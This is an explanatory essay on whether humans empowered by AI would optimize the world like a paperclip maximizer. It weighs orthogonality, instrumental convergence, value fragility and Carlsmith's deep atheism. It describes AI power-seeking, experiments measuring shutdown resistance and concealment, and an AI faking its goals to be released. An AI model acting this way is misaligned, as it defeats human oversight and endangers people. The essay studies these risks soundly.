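# Would humans empowered by AI optimize the world as ruthlessly as a paperclip maximizer?

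## What would it mean for people to act like a paperclip maximizer?

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power, it would turn everything it could reach, including people, into paperclips or paperclip factories. Writers on the risks of AI use the example to show how a machine could destroy humanity without malice or errors in its reasoning. Little in the example depends on the agent being a machine. The danger comes from a powerful agent wanting something that others do not, with nothing to stop it from harming them to get it. People also want things that other people do not, and AI may give some of them more power than anyone has ever held. The symmetry worry is that the reasons for distrusting a powerful AI with the wrong goals may apply equally to powerful humans.

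Philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it starts transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The original paper also raises the risk of selfish human owners. Just before the paperclip story, it describes a scenario in which the builders decide to make a superintelligence that serves only them instead of humanity.

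Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about losing control of AI, had already used paperclips in this way on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki article on the online forum LessWrong, many readers thought the story was about a badly chosen instruction, in which people ask for paperclips and get far too many. Yudkowsky later said he had meant that people try to give the AI one goal, but it internally ends up with another that looks arbitrary to them, such as filling space with tiny molecular squiggles. His version is closer to the human case, since nobody writes down a person's goals either, and they come from evolution, upbringing and luck.

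In both versions, the machine is a maximizer because of its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. For the paperclip maximizer, that number is the count of paperclips. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results and picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose one plan is sure to yield 4 million paperclips, and another has an even chance of yielding 10 million or none. The second scores 0.5 × 10 million = 5 million, so the machine chooses it. If that plan would also poison a city, the poisoning would affect the score only if it changed the number of paperclips.

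### Why the machine is dangerous

The argument rests on two ideas. The first, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions: a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build.

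In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would do the research, build the factories and remember to eat. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could use all of the same reasoning without being paid.

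Yudkowsky argues that intelligence would not lead a paperclip maximizer to decide that paperclips are pointless and find something better to want. The machine would judge a change of goals, like everything else, by how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if it stopped wanting them. He compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he could foresee the killings. The same reasoning would also preserve a good goal. When Yudkowsky pressed the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) to say which step of the argument he denied, Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not automatically nice.

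If the orthogonality thesis is right and intelligence does not bring good goals with it, then giving a ruler the intelligence of an AI need not improve what the ruler wants. The thesis gives no reason to think that people's goals are arbitrary, and Bostrom himself describes human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of possible minds.

The other idea, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain power. Whether an agent wants paperclips or more decimals of pi, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, grows smarter, improves its technology and gathers resources. It also has a reason to remove anyone who might interfere, including humans, whom it could also use as raw material. An older version of LessWrong's wiki article *Paperclip maximizer* opens with Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor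 loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. The catastrophe requires the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments do not establish it.

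In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea with a formal model. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite set of outcomes. It has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. If option A leaves open everything that option B does and more, the best plan under A is at least as good as the best plan under B, whatever the agent's utility function, so a maximizer never loses by taking A.

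Two options are hard to compare by power when neither includes everything the other offers. An agent that would be content with nearly any outcome wants the power to rule out a few disasters, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to secure a few rare successes. Tarsney proves that no power ranking that covers every pair of options can reliably predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

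Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every maximizer, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent that would otherwise have little influence might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may not help us much in predicting what agents will do in a world of many rival powers, where nobody can hope for that much control and trying to get it is dangerous.

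Tarsney's model treats an agent's goals as if they were drawn at random, which suits a mind we know nothing about. We know more about people, including that most have scruples that compete with their wish for money. Thorstad's bank robbery example is therefore a better argument about humans than about AIs. Its weakness is that it involves an ordinary person and an ordinary temptation. Control over the whole world would be a much greater temptation, and the people who come close to it may not be ordinary.

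Experiments on current AI systems are also evidence against a simple drive towards power. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) made leading models the administrators of a Linux computer system in a sealed test environment and looked for behaviour such as gathering needless resources, resisting shutdown and hiding what they were doing. Their corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed the language model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that directly rewards success at an objective. The rate of instrumental behaviour rose from 25.0 percent to 46.1 percent at around step 200, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. Rewarding a system for success evidently does not push it steadily towards power. But a system administering a computer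 is far from being able to take control of the world, and Tarsney expects the pull towards power to be strong when a system is close to that point.

### Two harms

An AI is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would count. In this weak sense, every person is misaligned with every other person. To be dangerous in the way a paperclip maximizer is, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or want something else so much that it gave that loss little weight.

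The comparison with a paperclip maximizer also depends on which human goals we consider. People's present wishes contain mistakes, so philosophers often appeal to idealized values, meaning what a person would value after learning more and reflecting in ways they endorse. Bostrom's 2003 paper has an early version, in which a superintelligence estimates how people would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and sharper minds. Two people might still disagree after all that thought. It is a further question whether even a small disagreement would ruin a future that one of them controlled, as the claim of value fragility implies.

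In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two disasters that people usually conflate when they warn about an AI with the wrong goals ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer). In the first, the AI kills people, robs them or overthrows their governments. In the second, it gains enough power to decide how most of the future's resources are used, including distant galaxies that nobody owns, and uses them for something that others find worthless.

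To show that the second harm can happen without the first, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. They are also cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, so they come to own most of what there is through fair trade alone. They never violate their neighbours' rights, and the neighbours live safely on estates that would look enormous today, but nearly all the rest of the reachable universe becomes paperclips.

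Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but different in kind from murder and conquest. A country that fights off an invader may use force that it could not justify against a country that merely beat it to uninhabited land. On this view, people may defend themselves against a killer who uses nanobots, while they can compete with the paperclip lovers, try to persuade them and complain. Liberal norms, the rules of tolerance, consent, rights and property that let people with different values live together, clearly forbid the killing but give much less guidance about the galaxies.

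A paperclip maximizer would both kill people and waste the stars, but humans with AI might do one without the other. They might refuse to kill anyone and still use the stars for something that most of humanity would regard as rubbish.

### Four conditions

An agent as ruthless as the paperclip maximizer has four features:

1. It has power that nobody can check.
2. Its wants are never satisfied.
3. It gives no weight to what others want.
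4. Its goals differ from theirs.

The paperclip maximizer meets all four conditions by definition, because it has the power in the story and its utility function determines the other three. People may meet some conditions and not others, and each is a matter of degree, so evidence can count for or against each one separately.

Unchecked power comes first because the others do limited damage without it. Bostrom's superintelligence could defeat any attempt to stop it. Even a very greedy agent has to deal with resistance if it lives among equals, and Bostrom notes in his 2012 paper that endless expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent with rivals of similar strength.

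A paperclip maximizer never has enough, because the number of paperclips has no natural limit. A person who wanted only a pleasant house and a quiet life could hold absolute power and leave nearly everything alone. But a modest goal doesn't guarantee restraint. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them forever, because each check makes success very slightly more certain and the AI has no other goal that needs the resources. An agent will stop only if it is willing to settle for good enough or has some other use for its time.

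Carlsmith offers a test of whether an agent gives weight to others' wishes. A visitor wakes up in an alien civilization and is strong enough to kill all the aliens and get away with it. If the visitor is what Carlsmith calls nice, the aliens' wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, though not the only reason that counts. The visitor need not adopt the aliens' goals. Giving weight to others' wishes matters most in determining whether an agent with the power to kill and rob would do so. It does less to protect the galaxies, because Carlsmith's paperclip lovers are kind and respect their neighbours' rights but still turn the galaxies into paperclips.

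Some human ideas fail the test. Classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that people should bring about as much happiness as possible, counts everyone's pleasure but in its pure form gives no separate weight to anyone's wish to go on living. Living bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, as Carlsmith observes, so a strict utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, replace them with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most. Few utilitarians want this, but a person could reach the same conclusion as a paperclip maximizer from a recognizably human moral theory.

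If everyone had the same goals, there would be little to disagree about. If everyone wanted paperclips above all else, for example, a paperclip maximizer would be doing what everyone wanted. How much goals differ also matters, since a future devoted to someone else's favourite music is much closer to what most people hope for than one full of paperclips.

Whether anyone would have unchecked power depends on what "empowered by AI" means. It could mean a single ruler whose AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the ruler no longer needs other people's cooperation. It could mean a small group, such as the owners of the most capable systems, which is the danger Bostrom raised in 2003. Or it could mean many people, each with AI help, so that everyone grows stronger without anyone dominating.

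In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith said that people today are quite comfortable with one another's different values. He thought people fear such differences partly because someone could seize "huge amounts of power over everyone else". A person with strange and boundless ambitions might therefore be catastrophic as the world's only ruler, but tolerable if everyone had AI help.

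## Does the case against trusting AI values also count against other people's values?

Many people who fear misaligned AI think that even an AI with almost the right goals could ruin the future. But people have only almost the same goals as one another. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why someone who accepts this argument about AIs should trust other people with the same power. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

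1. Whoever controls the future will optimize it extremely hard, so that it scores as high as possible by their own values.
2. If someone optimizes the future that hard for slightly wrong values, it will have almost no worth.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, even after reflection.
4. Therefore, by any one person's values, a future under almost anyone else's control would have almost no worth. Most people are paperclip maximizers relative to one another.

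The conclusion is more about waste than about murder, and it applies to your values as much as to other people's. If a woman filled her galaxies with her favourite kind of happiness, you might think them worthless, and she might think the same of yours.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks the premises can be questioned in many ways, and that a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, because they would not kill everyone and would make the future a good place to live. Taken to its limit, the argument would leave each person trusting only themselves. He objects that people who make the argument about AIs have not shown why it doesn't also apply to humans.

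### Why small differences might matter

The claim that a future optimized for slightly wrong values loses almost all its worth is known as value fragility, and it comes from Yudkowsky. He wrote that unless the goals shaping the future come in detail from human morality, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". To support this, he imagined minds that have nearly everything people value but lack one part:

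- **Boredom.** The mind finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- **Contact with reality.** The mind feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends, but it has no friends and discovers nothing.
- **Consciousness.** The mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

On this view, human values are necessary for a good future, but they may not be sufficient. Carlsmith's example is Stalin, a human few people would want in charge. Carlsmith also has friends who would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky's values.

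Yudkowsky is more generous in *In Praise of Boredom*. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he admits that trying to make such a short list is futile. He adds that if aliens had evolved just these few things, we might want to be friends with them. Such aliens would presumably differ from us in countless other ways. This suggests that losing certain parts of human value would be disastrous, which is a weaker claim than that any small difference would be, and most people have all three of the qualities he names.

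The best general argument for value fragility that Carlsmith knows of is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases stop agreeing when one is pushed to its extreme. Among familiar options, what scores well by your values usually scores well by mine. But an extreme search covers far more options, most of them unlike anything we have experienced, and the correlation may not hold there. If it fails completely, my favourite option is worth no more to you than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. The argument applies to any two sets of values, and it doesn't specify how much they must differ.

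The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route for several stops and then split toward opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not rob the poor. They built their theories to fit cases like these. But if they took their theories to extremes, Alexander suggests, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

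Even people with very similar theories could want very different universes. Negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, think much like classical utilitarians. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss, and the negative utilitarians for an empty one. Classical utilitarians could also disagree among themselves, since they would need an exact account of the best possible pleasure. Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is nicknamed hedonium, and Carlsmith imagines some of them settling on "hedonium-1" and others on "hedonium-2", with each group seeing the other's galaxies as a waste.

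Pessimists' arguments about AI give another reason to expect differences. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, predicts that the first artificial minds will be tangled, with no clearly separate goal. He expects what they end up wanting to depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct values in the same way.

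Carlsmith asks which part of the case against trusting AI values doesn't apply to humans. Human minds are tangled too, and the conclusions people reach also depend on where they started. Two people start much closer together than a person and an AI, but nobody has said how close is close enough to trust someone else's values. Reflection might bring people's values together, but Carlsmith regards that as a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

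Selfishness makes the problem worse. If Bob and Sally each want pleasure and status for themselves, they can have identical tastes and still want different futures. Hard optimization can even turn people with compatible wishes into rivals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, Katja Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A universe of red cubes would please them both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to keep energy from the other.

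### Choosing the best of a million futures

How much you lose from a small difference in values depends on the kind of difference. Suppose an agent looks at a million possible futures and picks the one that scores highest by its own measure. Its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with yours, where 1 means that the two always rise and fall together and 0 means that they have no such tendency. We can count your gain in standard deviations, a unit for how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, a future one standard deviation above average is better than about 84 percent of the others.

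First, suppose that both measures, and the difference between them, follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If you chose the best of a million futures yourself, it would score on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the middle. If the agent chooses, your score for its favourite is on average 0.9 times the agent's score, or about 4.4 standard deviations. The agent will probably not choose your favourite future, but you can still expect about 90 percent of the best available gain.

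In this case, you benefit when the agent searches harder. If it looked at a billion futures, you could expect about 5.5 of a possible 6.1 standard deviations, or 90 percent, and that proportion stays the same however many futures it considers.

Suppose the correlation is still 0.9 but the difference between the measures is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve, as with stock market returns. The agent's score for a future is your score plus an independent extra amount for something that it cares about and you don't. The extra is small for most futures, so the two measures usually agree. But in a million futures, the largest extra will typically be around 30 standard deviations, while hardly any future scores above 5 by your measure. The agent will therefore almost always pick a future for its extra, and that future will be little better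 for you than one drawn at random.

With a common heavy-tailed curve (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), your expected gain is only about 0.1 standard deviations out of a possible 4.9. If the agent searches a billion futures, your gain falls to about 0.01. When choosing among a handful of options, the same agent would serve you about as well as the agent in the normal case, so you couldn't tell them apart by watching them make small decisions.

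*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. It proves that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how the score's errors and the options' true worth are distributed. In one part of the paper, an agent accepts any option that scores above a bar, and the bar is raised without limit. If the error in the score is heavy-tailed and true worth has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected worth of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If large errors are rare enough, as they are on a bell curve, and true worth has no upper limit, expected worth grows without limit.

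These theorems describe what happens in the limit, so they can't be used to calculate how much a search of a given size would lose. They also assume that the error is independent of true worth, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably are not. In one case they describe, an agent judges very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors about middling ones. Nearly all the options that clear a very high bar are then middling ones that the agent has overrated. The expected gain would stay at one standard deviation or less, however high the bar, even though none of the errors are heavy-tailed.

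If the agent also wants things that compete with what you want for the same resources, you could even do worse than average. Alexander's train analogy is closer to this case, since a passenger on the wrong line gets further from home with every stop.

On the other hand, some small differences in values stay harmless under any amount of optimization. Suppose your score for any future never differs from the agent's by more than one point. The agent scores your favourite future at most one point lower than you do. It picks a future that it scores at least as high, and you score that choice at most one point lower than the agent does, so you lose at most two points. Value is fragile only if "slightly wrong" values can give familiar futures similar scores to yours but give some unfamiliar ones very different scores.

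Nobody knows which of these cases describes two humans. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested reward models by giving each one tens of thousands of pieces of text and looking at the spread of its scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the researchers could not rule out rare extremes among more than 10^2000 possible texts. We cannot ask two people to rate thousands of ways of using the galaxies, so we can only compare their judgements about ordinary life, where a harmless difference may look the same as a ruinous one. The answer also depends on which futures count as options and how we turn people's preferences into numbers, and there is no agreed way to decide either.

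### Forgetting the nose

Grace thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of mistake, because each removes one part of human value entirely. She compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child might do from memory. But programs that learn to make pictures of faces from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a system that learned human values from many examples probably wouldn't leave out boredom, though someone who tried to write down everything that matters in life might well forget it.

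She says she cannot describe a utility function that is close enough to a human one for an AI to learn it by mistake, yet would be an absolute disaster. An AI might have a slightly different idea of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction and a little less about joy, but it is hard to see why either difference would ruin the future.

This reply works at least as well for people as for AIs. Children learn much of what they value from many examples, with very similar brains. So we should expect most people to differ in how much weight they give to things, and only a few to lack something as important as sympathy. Psychopaths are an exception, and one with unchecked power could be as dangerous as Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

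But a program that generates pictures of faces is built to produce typical faces, and a maximizer selects whatever scores highest, even if it's far from typical. A closer comparison would be to search all possible images for the one that a face-recognition program scores as most like a face. If nothing keeps the images realistic, such searches tend to find noisy patterns that no person would call a face. So a program can be good at recognizing faces in photographs and still be badly wrong about the images it scores highest.

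People don't have to use the program that way, however. Image generators make excellent faces without searching for the most face-like image possible. A ruler with AI could likewise ask for the kind of future people already recognize as good, instead of the one with the highest score. Whether Grace's comparison is reassuring therefore depends on how hard people would optimize.

### Wanting what other people want

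One person's values can also refer directly to what another person wants. Suppose you often cook for a friend. You could learn her tastes and then cook from memory. If you became a brilliant cook, you might invent a dish that perfectly fits your idea of her tastes but that she can't stand. Or you could want her to have whatever she would like, and ask her. If her tastes changed, what you wanted for her would change too.

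This isn't a complete answer to extremal Goodhart, because two measures can diverge even if one of them refers to the other. In the example of the million futures, the agent's score was your score plus something extra, so the agent already wanted you to get what you wanted. You still gained almost nothing in the heavy-tailed case, because the agent cared so much about the extra part.

An agent's concern for other people's wishes therefore protects those people only if its other wants don't outweigh that concern. The concern might be enough if the agent's other values were satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources would almost fully satisfy them. It would also help if the agent treated other people's wishes as a limit on what it may do, which no amount of anything else could override.

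"What people want" is also ambiguous. A ruler who wanted everyone to get what they want could drug them so that they wanted very little. The ruler would have to decide whether to follow people's present wishes or their idealized values and, since people's wishes conflict, how much each person's count. Two rulers who both cared about everyone's wishes could make these decisions differently and create very different futures.

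Still, many people have values of this kind. Parents often want their grown children to live as the children would choose, even when the parents would have chosen differently. This reply gives less reason to think strict utilitarians are safe, since they care about other people's pleasure rather than their wishes.

### Would anyone optimize that hard?

The argument also assumes that whoever controls the future will push their values to the extreme. Grace points out that perfect maximization would take too much computation for any physical system, so real agents can only approximate it. She imagines a series of thermostats, the simplest of which turns the heating on and off, while a cleverer one also controls the windows. A thermostat much closer to a maximizer would renovate your house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. She thinks humans may not be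 very far along this range, but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

One reason to expect agents to become more like maximizers is that inconsistent preferences harm the agent that has them, so an intelligent agent has some reason to fix them. Grace doubts that this would always turn it into a maximizer. She imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that failed repairs like this are less common than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

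Much of the danger also depends on a single agent controlling everything. Carlsmith notes that at present, because of laws, incentives and other people's power, we don't usually have to find out what our neighbours would do if they controlled the galaxies.

In a related objection, a reader commenting on the essay argues that if sharing the world with powerful agents whose values differ from ours were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, because every new person reduces our share of power. The reader doubts that people would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million than one of 8 billion. We mostly gain from having more people to trade with and learn from, so this is a good reason not to fear other people's values in ordinary life. It is less reassuring about a person who controls everything and no longer needs to trade with anyone.

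Sharing power among many agents would not guarantee a good future either. Carlsmith observes that if one agent wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they might live in peace and still fill the universe with staples and thumbtacks. At least some of the agents would have to want something good and have enough power to protect it.

### What the replies mean for AI

All of these replies could apply to AIs too. AIs might learn human values from examples, as Grace suggests, and they might also care about people's wishes or not optimize very hard. Carlsmith notes that if small differences between people don't matter much, that could tell us something about small differences between people and AIs. Grace argues that human values cover a region of possible values, since people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. She sees no reason to expect a worse future under an AI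 whose values fell within that region than under humans other than you.

But an AI's values might be nowhere near that region. Grace acknowledges that training could accidentally produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its makers want, so that they will set it free. Its real goals could be almost anything. Would-be dictators also lie about what they want, but they are usually hiding something familiar, such as a wish for status or revenge. So the worry that an AI's values might differ slightly from ours applies to other people too, but the worry that its values might be completely alien does not.

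## What is deep atheism, and whom can it still trust?

The worry about other people's values is part of a broader outlook that Carlsmith calls deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence. His main example is Yudkowsky, whose fear of misaligned AI he sees as one result of this outlook. It is unclear why a deep atheist, who distrusts so much, should trust anyone's values, including his own.

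### What a deep atheist distrusts

An ordinary atheist thinks no good God made the world or watches over it. Carlsmith calls this shallow atheism, because many people who accept it still rely on something else to make things go well. They may expect nature to be harmonious, markets to reward what is useful, or clever people to be wise. A deep atheist does not expect any of these to produce a good future on its own.

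Much of the evidence comes from nature. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Old elephants starve after losing their last set of teeth. Some biologists once expected predators to evolve to have fewer young so that they wouldn't run out of prey. Yudkowsky considers this wishful thinking and cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles from the groups with the smallest populations. According to Yudkowsky, the beetles adapted by eating eggs and larvae.

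Carlsmith could not find that result in Wade's paper, and Wade reported more mixed results. Some of the low-population groups were more cannibalistic than the control groups, while others developed more slowly or produced fewer young. A population can stay small in many ways, and selection didn't favour the ones humans find acceptable.

Deep atheism sees the universe as indifferent rather than evil. Carlsmith compares the world to a shaken box of sand, and a good world to a sandcastle. Shaking the box will almost never make a sandcastle, and will usually leave something neither good nor bad. People who believe in a perfect creator have a reason to expect the sandcastle anyway. But the argument depends on what counts as good, because nearly any arrangement of sand would count as good if all that mattered were avoiding suffering.

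The sandbox also shows only what we should expect before looking. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but there are plenty of cars. Similarly, a person with no religious faith could conclude from the evidence that her parents, her doctor and her government are mostly reliable. Checking everything yourself takes effort, and it only helps if you are likely to do better than the people you are checking. Carlsmith therefore thinks that how much to trust something depends mainly on the evidence. He finds Yudkowsky very persuasive about death and suffering, but less so about the incompetence of other people and their institutions.

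### Could moral facts be trusted?

Yudkowsky expects intelligence to be extraordinarily good at steering the world, but that doesn't mean he trusts it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't determine where to steer. Carlsmith describes intelligence, on this view, as nature organized and amplified, but no kinder.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If it is true, and any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these facts and act on them, then we could still trust intelligence, whether in an AI or a human ruler. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer, for example, would learn that friendship matters and paperclips don't, and change its plans.

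Carlsmith mainly doubts the kind of realism that places moral facts outside the natural world. If such facts have no effect on nature, they have no effect on brains either, and it would be a coincidence if our moral intuitions matched them. People would have no better reason than a paperclip maximizer to think they had the right values. If reason can somehow detect the facts, aliens and AIs should eventually agree with us about morality, as they would about arithmetic. That would be reassuring, but Carlsmith thinks this view fits poorly with what scientists have learned about minds.

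Many moral realists hold that an intelligent AI would know what was right but might not care, just as people often agree that they should give more to charity and then don't. This kind of realism may be true, but it provides no protection, because the AI's good motives would still have to come from something other than its knowledge of what is right.

Carlsmith doesn't rule realism out. He thinks the strongest objection to it is that we seem to have no way of knowing about moral facts. But similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness, and solving them might make moral knowledge look less mysterious. He wants people to be able to notice if realism turns out to be true. A reader of his essay extends the comparison with mathematics and suggests that minds might converge on some moral principles, much as any advanced reasoner would probably use something like the natural numbers.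 The reader adds that this would not solve the problem of AI risk.

Yudkowsky has no moral facts to rely on, so he relies on human values. Evolution is indifferent to people, but it gave them a capacity for love and friendship. People's values also developed in response to what was around them, so it is no coincidence that the world contains things they value.

### Is the universe unfriendly?

In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen treats deep atheism more as a stance that people form through experience than as a theory. Losing a child to cancer may change your whole attitude to the world, even though it hardly changes your estimate of how many children die. Yudkowsky's history fits this account. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and he has written that losing trust in his parents' religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him.

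Nielsen expects that the term "deep atheism" won't catch on, because people object that it concerns the character of the universe rather than the existence of God. He counts C. S. Lewis as having been a deep atheist for a time while still believing in God, because after his wife died Lewis began to fear that God was cruel. Nielsen's best alternative is "cosmic pessimist", which he says also has problems. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that we trust and distrust people, so someone who distrusts nature is still treating it as a person.

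Nielsen calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He accepts that the universe looks indifferent, but finds it astonishing that small physical systems such as humans can understand their surroundings and improve them. We can easily imagine universes in which nothing could do this. In ours, several billion people will have enough to eat for most of their lives, learn to read and live past 70. Immune systems, courts and armies can make a small region fairly safe even if the universe as a whole is not.

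This is compatible with much of deep atheism, because Nielsen claims only that people can bring about good things, not that they happen unaided. The disagreement is over how gloomy to be. Nielsen's optimism is conditional, because he takes seriously the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, Bostrom's idea that civilizations tend to discover some technology that destroys them. If it is true, the abilities that let people build safe places also ensure that those places don't last. Nielsen says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism.

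Courts can work without judges who have perfect values, partly because other people can appeal against a judge's decisions or remove the judge. Someone could therefore distrust every individual and still trust an arrangement those individuals form together.

### From distrust to control

Carlsmith argues that deep atheism can easily turn into a wish for control, because if nothing else will make the future good, someone has to do it. His example is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is Alexander's name for uncoordinated competition. Competitors who sacrifice something good for more power are more likely to win, so over time competition can destroy everything else that people value. Alexander concludes that the only way to prevent this is to put a "Gardener over the entire universe" who optimizes for human values. He recognizes that central control might produce another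 Stalin, and he calls the choice a very hard problem.

Yudkowsky also thinks survival may require enormous power, because someone must use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't actually advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Anyone with enough power to do that could use it for many other things. He also says he wants to "eat the galaxies", meaning he wants to fill them with living beings who look at the universe with wonder.

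A paperclip maximizer wants power over the galaxies, but in a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, any sufficiently intelligent agent would want the same by default. On this view, the maximizer is bad because it wants paperclips, not because it wants power. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable, since people have learned from history to be suspicious of anyone who seeks great power, even for a good cause.

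Carlsmith also thinks the picture is too simple. Scruples and modest wants limit how much power people seek, and someone who would accept power if it came with no drawbacks or moral problems is very different from someone trying to become a dictator. He considers it one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk to claim that intelligent agents will all seek power in dangerous ways.

The picture also weakens an ordinary reason for letting others lead, which is that they are wiser. You might think Abraham Lincoln should be president instead of you for that reason. But if you could both use advanced technology to become as wise and knowledgeable as you liked, the main remaining difference would be what each of you cared about, and you would probably prefer your own values to his.

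### Trusting only yourself

Yudkowsky's distrust doesn't fully extend to humanity. He doesn't trust everything people do now, but he thinks the future could go well if their idealized values guided it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith follows this distrust to the conclusion that, if value is fragile enough, you should trust only yourself with the future.

But your values change too. You might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion, and never care about quite the same things again. A still stricter deep atheist would trust only herself at this moment. She would need to become dictator before her values changed, but they would already have changed by the time she finished planning. Carlsmith says the assumptions lead in this direction, but this is not Yudkowsky's view.

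One reader replied that they don't trust even their present self with unlimited power, partly because power corrupts. They also don't know how to reflect well except in the company of many equals. If reflecting well requires equals, a dictator who wanted to discover her idealized values would no longer have the people she needed to help her.

The premises also count against trusting one's present self. People would have to resolve their inner conflicts before anyone could optimize the galaxies for what they wanted, and by then their values would have changed, perhaps by more than indigestion would change them. Someone who thinks that any small change in values is ruinous should therefore not trust even herself to direct the optimization, so the strictest version of deep atheism leaves nobody to trust.

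Some people would take this as a refutation of the premises. Most of us are confident that we will be about as trustworthy next week as we are today, so if a theory implies that next week's self would make the universe worthless, perhaps the theory is wrong. This is a fair objection to the claim that even small differences in values are ruinous. But it doesn't show that the differences between two people are harmless, and our confidence about next week is based only on ordinary life.

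Many people believed that nobody could safely rule the universe alone well before they had heard of AI. That belief isn't absurd, but it is absurd to conclude from it that *you* should rule the universe, which follows only if somebody has to. Carlsmith suggests treating the problem as one of the balance of power as well as of values.

Another reader imagines that everyone wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care whether others starve. Each person would be a terrible dictator from everyone else's point of view, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. So a future that includes your values may be good enough for you, even if they don't control it.

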